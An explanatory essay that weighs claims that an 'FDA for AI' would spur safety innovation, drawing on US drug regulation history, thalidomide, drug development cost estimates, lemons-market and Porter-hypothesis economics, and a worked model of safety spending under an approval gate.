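# Does safety regulation spur innovation in safety? The evidence from drug companies and what it implies for AI developers

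## What is the claim that safety rules make companies innovate in safety?

Approval regulation bars a company from selling a product until a public body has reviewed evidence about it and agreed to the sale. Most governments regulate medicines this way, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does so. People usually defend such rules on the grounds that they keep dangerous products away from buyers. Some make the more ambitious claim that the rules also change what companies invent. They argue that a firm that must show its product is safe before selling it will put money and good people into safety, and that its rivals will have to do the same. Some advocates of AI regulation now cite the drug industry as a precedent and apply this argument to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

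Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the non-profit Future of Life Institute, made the argument in a November 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy. They were debating whether governments should ban superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than the whole human species. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the transcript by their host, Liron Shapira, Tegmark proposes an "FDA for AI". Lawmakers would name the harms that society will not accept, such as help with biological weapons, and a developer would have to persuade independent experts that its model keeps those risks small enough. The developer would choose how to do so. Tegmark gave the example of a promising antibiotic that contains some lead. Officials don't have to forbid lead, because the company's own scientists will try the drug without it once they find that they cannot show the lead to be safe.

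Tegmark said that the leading AI companies spend "maybe 1%" on safety, though he named no source for the figure, while Novartis, Pfizer and Moderna spend "way more than that on their clinical trials and safety". He attributed the difference to incentives. Whoever is first with a drug that meets the standards "makes a ton of money", he said, so drug companies respect their safety researchers as people who help them win. Ball replied that such a regime could well be worse for both safety and innovation.

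Emilia Javorsky, who is at the same institute as Tegmark, makes much the same case in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, but with a different mechanism. She argues that before the FDA had its powers, firms that paid for careful testing were at a disadvantage against firms that did not. Mandatory testing, in her account, removed that disadvantage and turned a race to the bottom into a "race to the top". Her argument depends on a level playing field, whereas Tegmark's depends on a prize. A rule can create the first without the second, since a level playing field removes a reason to neglect safety but doesn't give firms a reason to excel at it.

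### The five links

Tegmark's argument is a chain of five claims:

1. A testing requirement raises spending on safety. Companies that face one put a larger share of their research and development budgets into safety than they otherwise would.
2. The money yields new methods and not only paperwork. This could fail if companies met the rule by producing more of the reports they already know how to write.
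3. Products become safer. New methods might go unused, or might improve a test result without sparing anybody harm.
4. Firms compete on safety, trying to outdo one another where they could all stop at the regulator's minimum.
5. The same would happen in AI, although the products, the customers and the available tests are different.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the next. Spending could rise a great deal but go entirely to compliance. Products on the market could become safer without innovation if the regulator rejects the worst ones. The claim that companies will compete on safety seems the most doubtful, even before we consider any data. In Tegmark's account, the money goes to the first firm to meet the standard, which gives firms a reason to meet it quickly but no obvious reason to exceed it. Javorsky concedes something similar about drugs, writing that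 if the threshold for approval is fairly low, "many companies will strive to simply hit that adequate threshold".

### How US drug law came to require approval

Under the first federal drug law, passed in 1906, a company could sell a medicine without first giving the government any information about it (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee then sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. It killed 107 people, many of them children. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which for the first time required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

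The 1938 law required a manufacturer to file an application, but the manufacturer could start selling if the agency did not stop it within 60 days, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). Because the law did not require the agency's explicit approval, it was not full approval regulation.

This was the law in force when the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative from the German firm Chemie Grünenthal that doctors abroad were also giving to pregnant women for morning sickness. Tegmark used the drug as his main example in the debate, and said that it had caused over a hundred thousand American babies to be born without arms or legs. He had both the number and the country wrong. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015), a scientific review, puts the worldwide toll at more than 10,000 children,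 though nobody will ever know the true figure because many affected pregnancies ended in miscarriage or stillbirth. Companies sold the drug in 46 countries, but not in the United States, because the FDA withheld its approval throughout the disaster, from 1957 to 1962.

The application was one of the first to reach Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. She had seen reports of nerve damage in patients taking the drug and worried about its use in pregnancy. Merrell kept sending what it considered proof of safety, but she kept asking for scientifically reliable evidence, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. About a year later, doctors in Germany and Australia traced clusters of severe birth defects to thalidomide. The agency's historian John Swann told The World (2013) that "the law did work in this case" and that the company's evidence looked more like testimonials than science.

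The drug still harmed Americans. While the application was pending, Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in what the company called clinical trials. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA ties 17 American births to the drug. Jennifer Vanderbes, who wrote a 2023 book on the American victims, thinks this is far too low, since doctors passed the pills on to colleagues and kept few records. In Scientific American's *Wonder Drug Explores Thalidomide’s Secret History and Harms in the U.S*, she estimates that the drug injured a couple of hundred people. The same gaps in the records make her estimate hard to verify, but even if she is right, Tegmark's figure is some 500 times too high.

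The corrected story arguably makes a stronger case for approval regulation than Tegmark's version, because in the corrected one the rule worked. But it supports only the modest claim that approval rules keep bad products out. Merrell faced a safety requirement and a very profitable market for sedatives, a combination that ought to start a race to the top. By Vanderbes's account, it sent its sales force to hospitals before it had approval and pressed Kelsey to approve the drug. It did not look for a safer sedative. One company's conduct under a weak law proves little about an industry, but Tegmark and Javorsky both chose this case.

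The scandal also rescued a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly on drug prices and extravagant advertising. After thalidomide he added provisions that the FDA had drafted, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to show its efficacy in "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies. The FDA had to approve a drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a company could sell it if the FDA did not object. Companies also had to report serious side effects of drugs on the market and get informed consent from people in trials, which many of Merrell's patients never had the chance to give. Economists still disagree about how the law affected the supply of new drugs.

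### The path from laboratory to pharmacy

A drug company today tests a new drug in a fixed series of stages. Before any person takes the drug, the company tests it in cell cultures and animals (preclinical testing). It then has to show the FDA its animal results and its plan for human trials, and a separate ethics board also reviews the plan. Human trials usually run in three phases. The typical sizes and lengths below come from Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*.

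| Stage | Subjects | Purpose | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Cell cultures and animals | Chemical properties, safety and effects in living organisms | 2–6.5 years |
| Phase I | 20–80 healthy volunteers | Basic safety and blood levels at different doses | 1.5 years |
| Phase II | Up to 100 people who have or may develop the disorder | Effectiveness, dose range, side effects | 2 years |
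| Phase III | 300–30,000 people with the disorder | Best dose, further evidence on benefit and side effects, comparison with a placebo or existing drugs | 3.5 years |

About 70% of drugs in human trials move on from Phase I and 33% from Phase II, according to the patient-information site MedShadow, and the FDA gives 25–30% for Phase III. Multiplied together, those rates mean that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that start trials get through all three phases.

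The company then compiles its results in a new drug application. FDA reviewers check whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether the labelling is appropriate, and whether the manufacturing methods are good enough to guarantee the drug's identity, strength and purity (Congressional Research Service, 2012).

Nobody can know all of a drug's harms when it is approved, as FDA's *Step 5*, a guide for patients, acknowledges. One reason is that trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of including a case. Regulators therefore rely on post-market surveillance, the collection of evidence on harms after a product is on sale. The FDA keeps a database of reported adverse events and uses it to change labels and, rarely, to reconsider an approval, according to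 FDA's *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs*. Of 222 new drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010, 32% later had a safety event, which the FDA defines as a new boxed warning, a withdrawal on safety grounds or an official safety communication. Many of these were warnings about products that stayed on sale, so the figure is not a failure rate. It does show that meeting the standard is weaker evidence of safety than Tegmark's account of companies racing to meet it suggests.

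### Testing, innovation and efficacy

"Safety" in Tegmark's comparison covers at least three kinds of work, and the argument changes depending on which one a company is paying for.

Safety testing measures how harmful a product is, without necessarily making it less harmful. For example, Vargesson explains that mice, the usual laboratory animal when thalidomide was developed, are less sensitive to the drug than rabbits or monkeys. Drug developers have since moved to testing in several species. A study in pregnant rabbits could have revealed the danger, but it would not have made the drug any safer.

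Safety innovation is a new product feature or method that reduces harm, or that finds it earlier or more cheaply. Doctors now prescribe thalidomide for multiple myeloma and for complications of leprosy, though the molecule is no safer for an embryo than it was in 1960. The innovation is in how the drug is prescribed. *Thalidomide—Then and Now*, a medical case report, describes the present American programme, in which women who could become pregnant must register, use two forms of contraception, complete a monthly survey and take pregnancy tests before they can have a prescription. In Brazil, which is a rough comparison, researchers have identified a new generation of injured children. Vargesson attributes the injuries to leprosy patients who shared the medicine or did not know of the danger.

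The line between testing and innovation is blurry. Adding rabbits to the standard tests was an innovation because it revealed harm that tests on mice had missed, but later rabbit studies are routine testing. A company may well record both as the same expense.

Proof of efficacy is a separate requirement from proof of safety. Before the 1938 law, a former shirt salesman named Lee Barlett sold Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, as a treatment for diabetes. Meadows recounts that federal lawyers took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but they had to prove that he knew it was worthless, and the jury sided with him. Because a weed extract could pass every test for poison and still fail to treat diabetes, only a requirement to show that it worked would have kept Banbar off the market.

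Drug companies test whether a drug is safe and whether it works in the same Phase II and III trials, with the same patients and the same budget. So when Tegmark refers to what Pfizer spends on "clinical trials and safety", he includes a lot of money spent on finding out whether drugs work. How much more drug companies spend on safety than AI developers do depends on how much of the trial spending counts as safety spending.

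## How much do drug companies spend on safety?

Drug companies almost certainly spend far more than 1% of their research and development budgets on safety, so Tegmark was right that the share is higher. Depending on what counts as safety, the same cost figures can yield a share of about 13%, 38% or 87%.

### Why no company reports a safety share

Suppose a company runs a Phase III trial of a blood-pressure drug. At each clinic visit a nurse takes the patient's blood pressure, asks about dizziness and draws blood to check the kidneys. The company pays once for the visit, the doctors, the placebo group and the statisticians, and uses them all to learn about both benefit and harm.

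Economists call this a joint cost, and there is no single correct way to divide it. Dropping the safety measurements and keeping the rest of the trial might save the company only the price of some laboratory tests and paperwork. But a study of safety alone would still need most of the patients, visits and staff. Safety could therefore account for a small part of the trial's cost or nearly all of it, depending on which calculation you use.

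Companies also keep their spending on individual drugs private. *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs* (Wouters, Berenbrok and colleagues, 2022) uses public spending figures, which were available for only 63 of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières did disclose its costs for one trial of treatments for drug-resistant tuberculosis. *Cost analysis of the TB-PRACTECAL clinical trial on novel tuberculosis treatment regimens* (Gotham, Martin and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at €33.9 million, or €61,460 per patient, and breaks it down by cost category, year and trial site. Even with accounts like these, someone would still have to decide how much of the cost of each clinic visit to count as safety spending.

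### What a new drug costs

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) gives the best recent breakdown by stage. It uses prices from thousands of clinical trial contracts to estimate that a company pays an average of $172.7 million, in 2018 dollars, for one successful drug. Of this, $11.8 million goes to preclinical work, $7.1 million to Phase I, $21.0 million to Phase II, $89.3 million to Phase III, $2.6 million to the FDA's review and $40.9 million to Phase IV, which studies drugs already on sale.

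That total leaves out the drugs that fail. By the same estimates, only 8.5% of the candidates that enter nonclinical work reach the market, so a company pays for about twelve candidates for each approval. At $11.8 million per candidate, nonclinical work costs $139 million per approved drug ($11.8 million divided by 0.085). Counting the failures at every stage raises the total to $515.8 million.

A third total, $879.3 million, adds the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited for the drug. Sertkaya and colleagues set it at 11% a year, so a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as about three dollars.

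The other main source is a yearly survey by PhRMA, the trade association for large US drug companies. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (2026), a handbook from EFPIA, the equivalent European association, gives the survey's results for 2024. The table compares these results with the three totals above.

| Stage | Sertkaya: one approved drug | Sertkaya: with failures | Sertkaya: with failures and capital | PhRMA survey, 2024 |
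|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | 6.8% | 27.0% | 40.2% | 15.0% |
| Phases I–III | 68.0% | 60.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| FDA review | 1.5% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Phase IV | 23.7% | 7.9% | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| Uncategorised | – | – | – | 30.0% |
| Total | $172.7m | $515.8m | $879.3m | – |

The survey is getting less informative, as members left 30% of their spending uncategorised in 2024, compared with 18.2% in 2021 (PhRMA 2022). Of the spending they did categorise in 2024, 21% went to nonclinical work, 64% to trials, 4% to review and 11% to Phase IV. This is fairly close to the column with failures, as we should expect, because a company's budget includes spending on failed drugs but not the cost of capital.

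Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, took a different route. They compared what 268 companies told investors they spent on research with the number of patients in the companies' trials, and derived a cost for each month that a patient spends in a trial. They then applied this cost to 38 drugs approved in 2019. The method spreads early research and overheads across the patients, so it can't split a drug's cost by stage. It does show how uneven the costs are:

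| What the figure includes | Median drug | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $150m | $369m |
| Plus cost of capital | $193m | $525m |
| Plus discontinued drugs | $708m | $1.31bn |

Leaving out just two of the 38 drugs cuts the final mean by about a quarter, to $950 million.

All of these figures are well below the estimate by DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), which the industry's defenders and critics have argued over for years. They put the mean cost at about $2.8 billion in 2018 dollars, including the cost of failed drugs and the cost of capital. They used confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies, according to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*. DiMasi had been making such estimates since 1991, and in constant 2022 dollars they rose from $594 million that year to $1.4 billion in 2003 and $3.3 billion in 2016, by EFPIA's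 conversion.

Failures and the cost of capital explain much of the difference between the totals, as both tables show. Mulcahy and colleagues use a capital rate of 8.1% a year and leave out Phase IV, while Sertkaya and colleagues use 11%. The source of the data also matters, even before any adjustment. The companies in DiMasi's study reported $339.3 million in trial costs for each drug, almost three times the $117.4 million that the contract prices imply. Outside researchers cannot check the companies' figures, and the contract-based estimate may miss early trials and trials outside the United States.

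Simoens and Huys (2021), in *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, reviewed the published estimates and found that they ranged from $944 million to $2.8 billion per drug, including the cost of failed drugs. Estimates of the share spent on clinical development varied much less, from 50% to 58%, though few studies gave a breakdown. This agreement helps in estimating the share spent on safety, which depends on how spending is divided between stages rather than on the total.

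### Three ways to count

The calculation below uses the column with failures, because that is closest to an actual budget. It needs the three trial phases separately. Dividing each phase's outlay by the chance that a drug entering it reaches the market gives $57 million for Phase I, $101 million for Phase II and $154 million for Phase III. These sum to the $312 million that Sertkaya and colleagues report for trials as a whole. (Their success rates are more optimistic than the FDA's rough ones. They imply that 14 of every 100 drugs entering trials get through all three phases, not 6 or 7.)

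A narrow definition of safety spending covers toxicology (tests for poisonous effects in cells and animals), human studies done only for safety, and surveillance of drugs on sale. A middle definition adds the rest of Phase I and part of the later trials. The broad definition takes in everything after discovery, the work of finding and designing the molecule. Here is how each would divide $100 of a company's research and development budget:

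| Stage | Budget | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | $27.00 | $6.75 (a quarter) | $6.75 (a quarter) | $13.50 (half) |
| Phase I | $11.00 | $2.75 (a quarter) | $11.00 (all) | $11.00 (all) |
| Phases II and III | $49.50 | $0 | $16.50 (a third) | $49.50 (all) |
| FDA review | $4.60 | $0 | $0 | $4.60 (all) |
| Phase IV | $7.90 | $3.95 (half) | $3.95 (half) | $7.90 (all) |
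| Total | $100.00 | $13.45 | $38.20 | $86.50 |

The fractions in brackets are assumptions, not findings by Sertkaya and colleagues, and some are easier to defend than others:

- **Toxicology is a quarter of nonclinical spending.** That is about $3 million per candidate. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, prices animal experiments at $0.5 million to $5 million, so a quarter is at least plausible.
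- **Discovery is half of nonclinical spending.** PhRMA counts everything from the synthesis of a compound to its first use in people as a single category, which mixes designing drugs with testing them.
- **Studies done only for safety are a quarter of Phase I.** An example is a small study in volunteers to see whether a drug disturbs the heart's rhythm.
- **Safety is a third of Phases II and III.** This is the joint cost again, and any fraction would be a convention.
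- **Surveillance is half of Phase IV.** EFPIA labels the whole category "pharmacovigilance", meaning the monitoring of side effects, but PhRMA defines it as any research on a drug after it goes on sale. That could include trials of new uses.

The nonclinical total is itself uncertain. Sertkaya and colleagues had no direct data on nonclinical costs, so they used the ratio of nonclinical to clinical costs from DiMasi's confidential survey. They note that an earlier study found much lower nonclinical costs.

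These shares depend on our assumptions. If toxicology is only a tenth of nonclinical spending, no Phase I study is purely for safety, and surveillance is a quarter of Phase IV, the narrow share falls to about 5%. If toxicology is half of nonclinical spending, half of Phase I is purely for safety, and surveillance is all of Phase IV, it rises to 27%. The middle share rises from 27% to 46% as the fraction of the later trials that we count as safety spending rises from a tenth to a half. The broad share is 73% if all nonclinical work is discovery and 100% if none of it is.

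Leaving out failed drugs changes the result less than one might expect. Applied to the costs of a single approved drug, the same fractions give 15%, 39% and 97%. Toxicology costs fall without failed candidates to test, but Phase IV becomes a much larger share of the total, which offsets the fall.

So even the lowest of these figures is several times Tegmark's 1%. But the narrow count best fits what people usually mean by a safety budget, and it excludes most of a drug company's research spending.

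### Does 50–90% go to quality and safety?

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates that 50–90% of drug research and development spending goes to "quality and safety measures", and contrasts this with low single-digit percentages at AI companies.

The essay explains its estimate with the example of a drug that costs $1 billion, of which $330 million goes to failed candidates, $225 million to preclinical work, $335 million to clinical trials and $100 million to process development and manufacturing. Failed candidates, preclinical work and trials together make up 89%, about the top of the estimated range. Without preclinical work, the share is 66.5%. Both figures include the full cost of trials that also test whether the drug works, and the cost of drugs abandoned because they didn't work. Elsewhere the essay ranks "effectiveness evaluation" as the second-largest cost, after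 safety evaluation, but the example doesn't list it separately. The author concedes that the costs are difficult to separate.

The narrow count stays well below 50% even on its most generous assumptions. The middle count reaches 50% only if safety accounts for at least 57% of the cost of Phases II and III, which is hard to justify because companies also need those trials to prove efficacy. The broad count, at 87%, is well inside the range. The published estimate therefore holds only if nearly everything a company does after discovery counts as quality and safety.

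Counting spending on quality as well as safety adds too little to support the essay's claim. The essay includes the overhead of good manufacturing practice, the rules that keep batches of a drug pure and consistent, but by its own figures this is roughly $44 million of the $1 billion. That adds 4 percentage points to the middle count, bringing it to 42%. The industry's survey is unlikely to contain a large additional sum for quality, since PhRMA excludes routine quality control from research and development.

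The broad definition is reasonable, since proof of efficacy protects patients from drugs like Banbar. But in a comparison with AI, if efficacy trials count as safety spending at Pfizer, an AI developer's tests of whether its model does its job should count too.

### What would companies spend without the rule?

Tegmark's first claim is about cause, and a drug company would presumably still do some testing without a regulator. Each of the three shares is therefore an upper limit on what the rule adds. The studies of drug costs don't allow a more precise estimate, because they cover drugs developed when approval was already compulsory.

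PhRMA reports that its members' spending on research and development rose from 11.8% of sales in 1983 to 21.2% in 2021. Congress had already made FDA approval compulsory in 1962, so the existence of that rule can't explain a rise that began two decades later. The FDA may have asked for more evidence over the years, though, so the trend doesn't show whether regulation increased spending either.

Massengill's elixir and Merrell's thin evidence on thalidomide suggest that some companies tested very little before 1962. But we know about these companies because their products went wrong. A firm that tested carefully would have caused no scandal, and Javorsky's race to the bottom could only have happened if such firms existed. These cases show that voluntary testing was unreliable, but not what a typical company spent on it.

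The main new requirement in the 1962 law was proof of efficacy. Phases II and III take about half of the budget, and companies run them on that scale largely because they have to show that the drug works, but they also collect a great deal of information about side effects. If the law raised spending on safety, it probably did so partly through the efficacy requirement.

Phase IV trials, which take place after a drug has been approved and is on sale, may be the best evidence in the current data of how companies behave voluntarily. The FDA sometimes makes these trials a condition of approval, but Mulcahy and colleagues left them out of their cost per drug because earlier research had found that companies complete only a fraction of the trials they owe. This suggests that companies test less when sales don't depend on it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because trials can also stall when patients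 see no reason to join a study of a drug they can already get from their doctor.

Companies do pay for some trials that no regulator demands, for example to support marketing claims. Because they want evidence that helps sell the drug, they have more reason to look for benefits than for rare harms. They also have a commercial reason to screen for toxicity early, because a candidate that fails in animals costs far less than one that fails in Phase III. But part of that incentive comes from regulation. Without compulsory trials, companies would run fewer expensive late-stage trials, so early screening would save them less money, and the remaining reasons to screen would be lawsuits, reputation and conscience.

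American companies can generally sell dietary supplements without the FDA's approval, so what supplement makers spend on testing would give some idea of what drug companies would spend if approval weren't required. Neither PhRMA's survey nor the studies of drug costs cover supplements, though. The comparison would also be imperfect, because a supplement maker often sells an ingredient that it can't patent, and rivals can then benefit from any trial it pays for. It would probably test less than a drug company would without the requirement, so using it as the baseline would overstate the requirement's effect.

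## Why might a testing requirement lead firms to invent safer products?

A company can meet a testing requirement by running more of the tests it already knows how to run. To expect it to invent something as well, we need a reason why the invention would pay better under the rule than without it. Economists have suggested three. Approval could help buyers recognise a safe product and pay more for it. The requirement could make harm so expensive that companies look for cheaper ways to avoid it. Or it could keep unapproved products off the market, so that any company whose product is approved can make a large profit.

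The gate is the closest of the three to Tegmark's argument and probably the most powerful, though its power depends heavily on how regulators design it. Oddly, under the gate, an invention that makes products safer can reduce the share of the budget that goes to safety.

### Buyers cannot see how safe a drug is

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows which is which. His main example was used cars. Suppose cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, with equal numbers at every value, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. At a price of $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of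 the better cars withdraw them, and the average car still for sale is worth only about $560 to a buyer. At any price, the average car for sale is worth less than the price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

Akerlof noted that buyers in such a market judge each product by the average, so the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. A company that invented a safer drug would pay for all of the research, but the drug would slightly improve the reputation of drugs in general.

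Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, argues that the quality of medicines is even harder to judge than that of used cars. The owner of a used car soon finds out whether it is a lemon, but a patient who recovers might have recovered without the medicine, and a side effect may take years to appear. People also respond differently to the same drug, so only a statistical study of many patients can show how good it is, and few practising doctors could run one. Economists call products "credence goods" when buyers can't judge their quality even after using them. In the nineteenth century, Katz writes, most medicines on sale did not work and many made patients worse, while the few manufacturers with something useful to sell could not get their message across to buyers.

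On this view, FDA approval is partly a service to the industry, because it certifies a new drug and so raises what patients and doctors will pay for it. Testing also costs less for a plainly safe and effective drug than for one with doubtful benefits and many complications, so requiring approval reduces the competition that good drugs face. Ghislandi and Kuhn (2016) formally model a similar idea, in which a drug company's research effort depends on what buyers will be able to learn when the drug is launched.

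Katz finds weaknesses in each way that companies might prove their drugs' quality without a regulator. Patients can't punish the maker of a bad drug by refusing to buy it again if they never learn that it was bad. A warranty is worth little when a court can't establish whether the drug failed. Private certifiers need money, and those who pay them may not want strict standards. The American Medical Association ran a Seal of Acceptance for drugs from 1929 but dropped it in the mid-1950s, mainly because it wanted advertising revenue, according to a history that Katz cites.

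The economist Sam Peltzman, whose 1973 study turned many of his colleagues against the 1962 drug law, rejected the certification argument. He reasoned that if approval added more to the value of drugs than it cost, companies would have introduced more new drugs after 1962, but they introduced fewer. Katz replies that the number of new drugs recovered from the 1980s onward, but concedes that science and other laws changed too. He concludes only that economists should count certification as a benefit when they evaluate drug regulation.

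Approval is pass or fail, so it helps a doctor tell an approved drug from a fraudulent remedy, but not a very safe approved drug from a barely adequate one. An analysis publicised by the American Sociological Association (2010) even describes today's drug industry as a market for lemons, in which companies can still profit from drugs that are less safe and less effective than they lead buyers to believe. Certification therefore gives a company a good reason to meet the standard, but rewards it for exceeding the standard only if buyers can see the difference. Katz observes that a market with a credible signal for each level of quality wouldn't need to ban the lower levels.

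### A rule makes harm expensive

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when something a business uses becomes more expensive, people invent ways of using less of it. If wages rise, for example, manufacturers look for machines that save labour. Economists call this induced innovation. A safety rule could have a similar effect by making harmful products more expensive to develop. If a drug that damages the liver would need extra studies and face a long delay, a quick test for liver damage becomes worth developing.

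Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, tested the idea on durable consumer goods that use energy. They found that neither energy prices nor regulations affected the overall rate of innovation, but that prices affected its direction for some products. In the working-paper version (1998), they associated a quarter to a half of the improvement in new models' energy efficiency with the rise in energy prices since 1973. The response to prices became much stronger once manufacturers had to label their products. This fits the lemons argument, since buyers can pay extra only for efficiency they can see.

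Energy bills are much easier to notice than rare side effects, so the result may not apply to safety. If it does, a safety rule would probably redirect invention more than increase it. Companies would produce more safety inventions and fewer of some other kind, and the rule would be worthwhile only if we preferred the new mix.

Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, was more optimistic. In a 1991 essay on pollution he argued that strict regulation could help the companies it applied to by leading them to innovate. Economists have called this the Porter hypothesis ever since, but they have not always meant the same thing by it. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, distinguished three versions:

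- The weak version is that a rule leads companies to invent cheaper ways of complying. They are still worse off than they would have been without the rule, because they could have used the money for something more profitable.
- The narrow version is that only certain kinds of rule encourage innovation, namely those that set the result and leave the method to the company.
- The strong version is that companies overlook profitable ideas until a new rule makes them look, and that what they then find more than repays the cost of complying.

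*Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) gives many examples of the strong version. One is Raytheon, an electronics and defence company that had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this was impossible, but they eventually adopted a reusable cleaning agent that lowered costs and raised the average quality of the boards. Porter and van der Linde argue that even profit-seeking companies miss many profitable improvements like this without regulation, because managers have limited attention and incomplete information.

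The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney doubted that regulation would lead firms to large savings. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they pointed out that Americans spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992 and recovered less than $2 billion in savings. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reports that later tests, mostly on pollution, have supported the weak version of the hypothesis, that regulation spurs innovation, better than the strong version, that the innovation more than repays the cost of complying.

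The case for an "FDA for AI" doesn't depend on the strong version, because society might want a rule that led to safer products even if companies lost money on it. The narrow version matters more, because Tegmark's example of the antibiotic with lead in it assumes the kind of rule that version describes.

Porter and van der Linde also argue that strict rules produce more innovation than lax ones. A company can meet a lax rule by treating its waste just before releasing it, but may have to redesign its whole production process to meet a strict one. Similarly, a drug company might respond to a lax rule by adding a warning to the label, and to a strict one by looking for another molecule.

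### Approval is worth more when copies have to wait

A fine or lawsuit costs a company some of its revenue from a product, but the company loses all of that revenue if regulators refuse to approve the product. A drug's revenue can be very large because patents or regulators keep copies off the market for a period called market exclusivity.

A US patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing. Katz reports that an average of about eight years pass between the grant of the patent and the FDA's approval of the drug, although Congress lets companies reclaim up to five years of lost time. The FDA also grants its own exclusivity, with or without a patent. A new compound gets five years, a drug for a rare disease gets seven, and a change to an existing drug can get three. The three-year term is probably the closest thing to a direct reward for making an old drug safer, but companies can also earn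 it for changes unrelated to safety.

Without exclusivity, few companies would pay for the trials. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Rethinking Pharmaceutical Innovation Policy* explains that a drug company produces two kinds of information: which compounds are promising, and whether those compounds are safe and effective. Both are expensive to discover and cheap to copy. If one company proved that a molecule was safe, its rivals could use that proof to sell the same molecule.

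A testing requirement might not lead to safer products if firms get no reward for meeting it. Companies often can't patent dietary supplements, for example, and Katz cites the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg, who expects that supplements would probably disappear from the market rather than improve if Congress held them to the same standard as drugs. The reward need not come from patents, however. Syed (2025), in *Does Pharma Need Patents?*, discusses phasing out drug patents and relying on a revised form of the exclusivity that regulators grant.

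### A worked example

A made-up example shows how much a testing requirement can change the value of a safety invention. Suppose a company can spend *s* million dollars on making a product safer, and every $35 million halves the remaining danger. Spending *s* then leaves a fraction e^(−s/50) of the original danger.

Without a gate, the company can sell the product however dangerous it is. If it spends nothing on safety, it expects harm to cost it $60 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Its total cost is therefore

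s + 60·e^(−s/50).

The company should spend on safety until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of harm. This happens when (60/50)·e^(−s/50) = 1, which gives s = 50·ln(1.2), or about $9 million.

Now suppose that the company needs approval, that approval is worth $1,000 million, and that its chance of getting it is 1 − e^(−s/50). For simplicity, we can ignore any harm it has to pay for afterwards. Its expected profit is

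1,000·(1 − e^(−s/50)) − s.

The best choice is now s = 50·ln(20), or about $150 million, and the company has a 95% chance of approval.

Then somebody invents a better method, such as a cell test that detects a toxic molecule early. The new method reduces the 50 in these formulas to 25, so about $17 million is enough to halve the danger. The table gives the results in millions of dollars. The last two rows assume that the company spends another $200 million on research unrelated to safety.

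| | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending before the invention | 9 | 150 |
| Safety spending after the invention | 22 | 92 |
| Danger remaining before | 83% | 5% |
| Danger remaining after | 42% | 2.5% |
| Value of the invention to the company | 12 | 83 |
| Safety share before | 4% | 43% |
| Safety share after | 10% | 32% |

The invention raises the expected profit of the company that faces a testing requirement from $800 million to $883 million, a gain of $83 million. It lowers the total cost of the company without a requirement from $59 million to $47 million, a saving of $12 million. The invention is therefore worth about seven times as much to the first company, and if it cost $40 million to develop, only that company would pay for it.

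Yet after the invention, that company spends less on safety, while the one without a gate spends more. A better method makes each dollar of safety work more productive, which is a reason to spend more, but it also leaves less danger to remove. A company that was spending little therefore tends to spend more, while one that had already removed most of the danger can reach the same level of safety for less money. With these formulas, the invention lowers spending whenever more than $100 million is at stake.

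This makes the safety share a poor measure of innovation. Judged by its share, the company with the gate would seem to have become more careless, even though it had halved the danger. A high share could mean a company is inventive, or that it is still using slow and expensive methods. So even if drug companies spend 13% or 38% of their research budgets on safety, we can't infer that regulation has made them good at inventing safer drugs. A rise from 1% at AI companies would be just as ambiguous.

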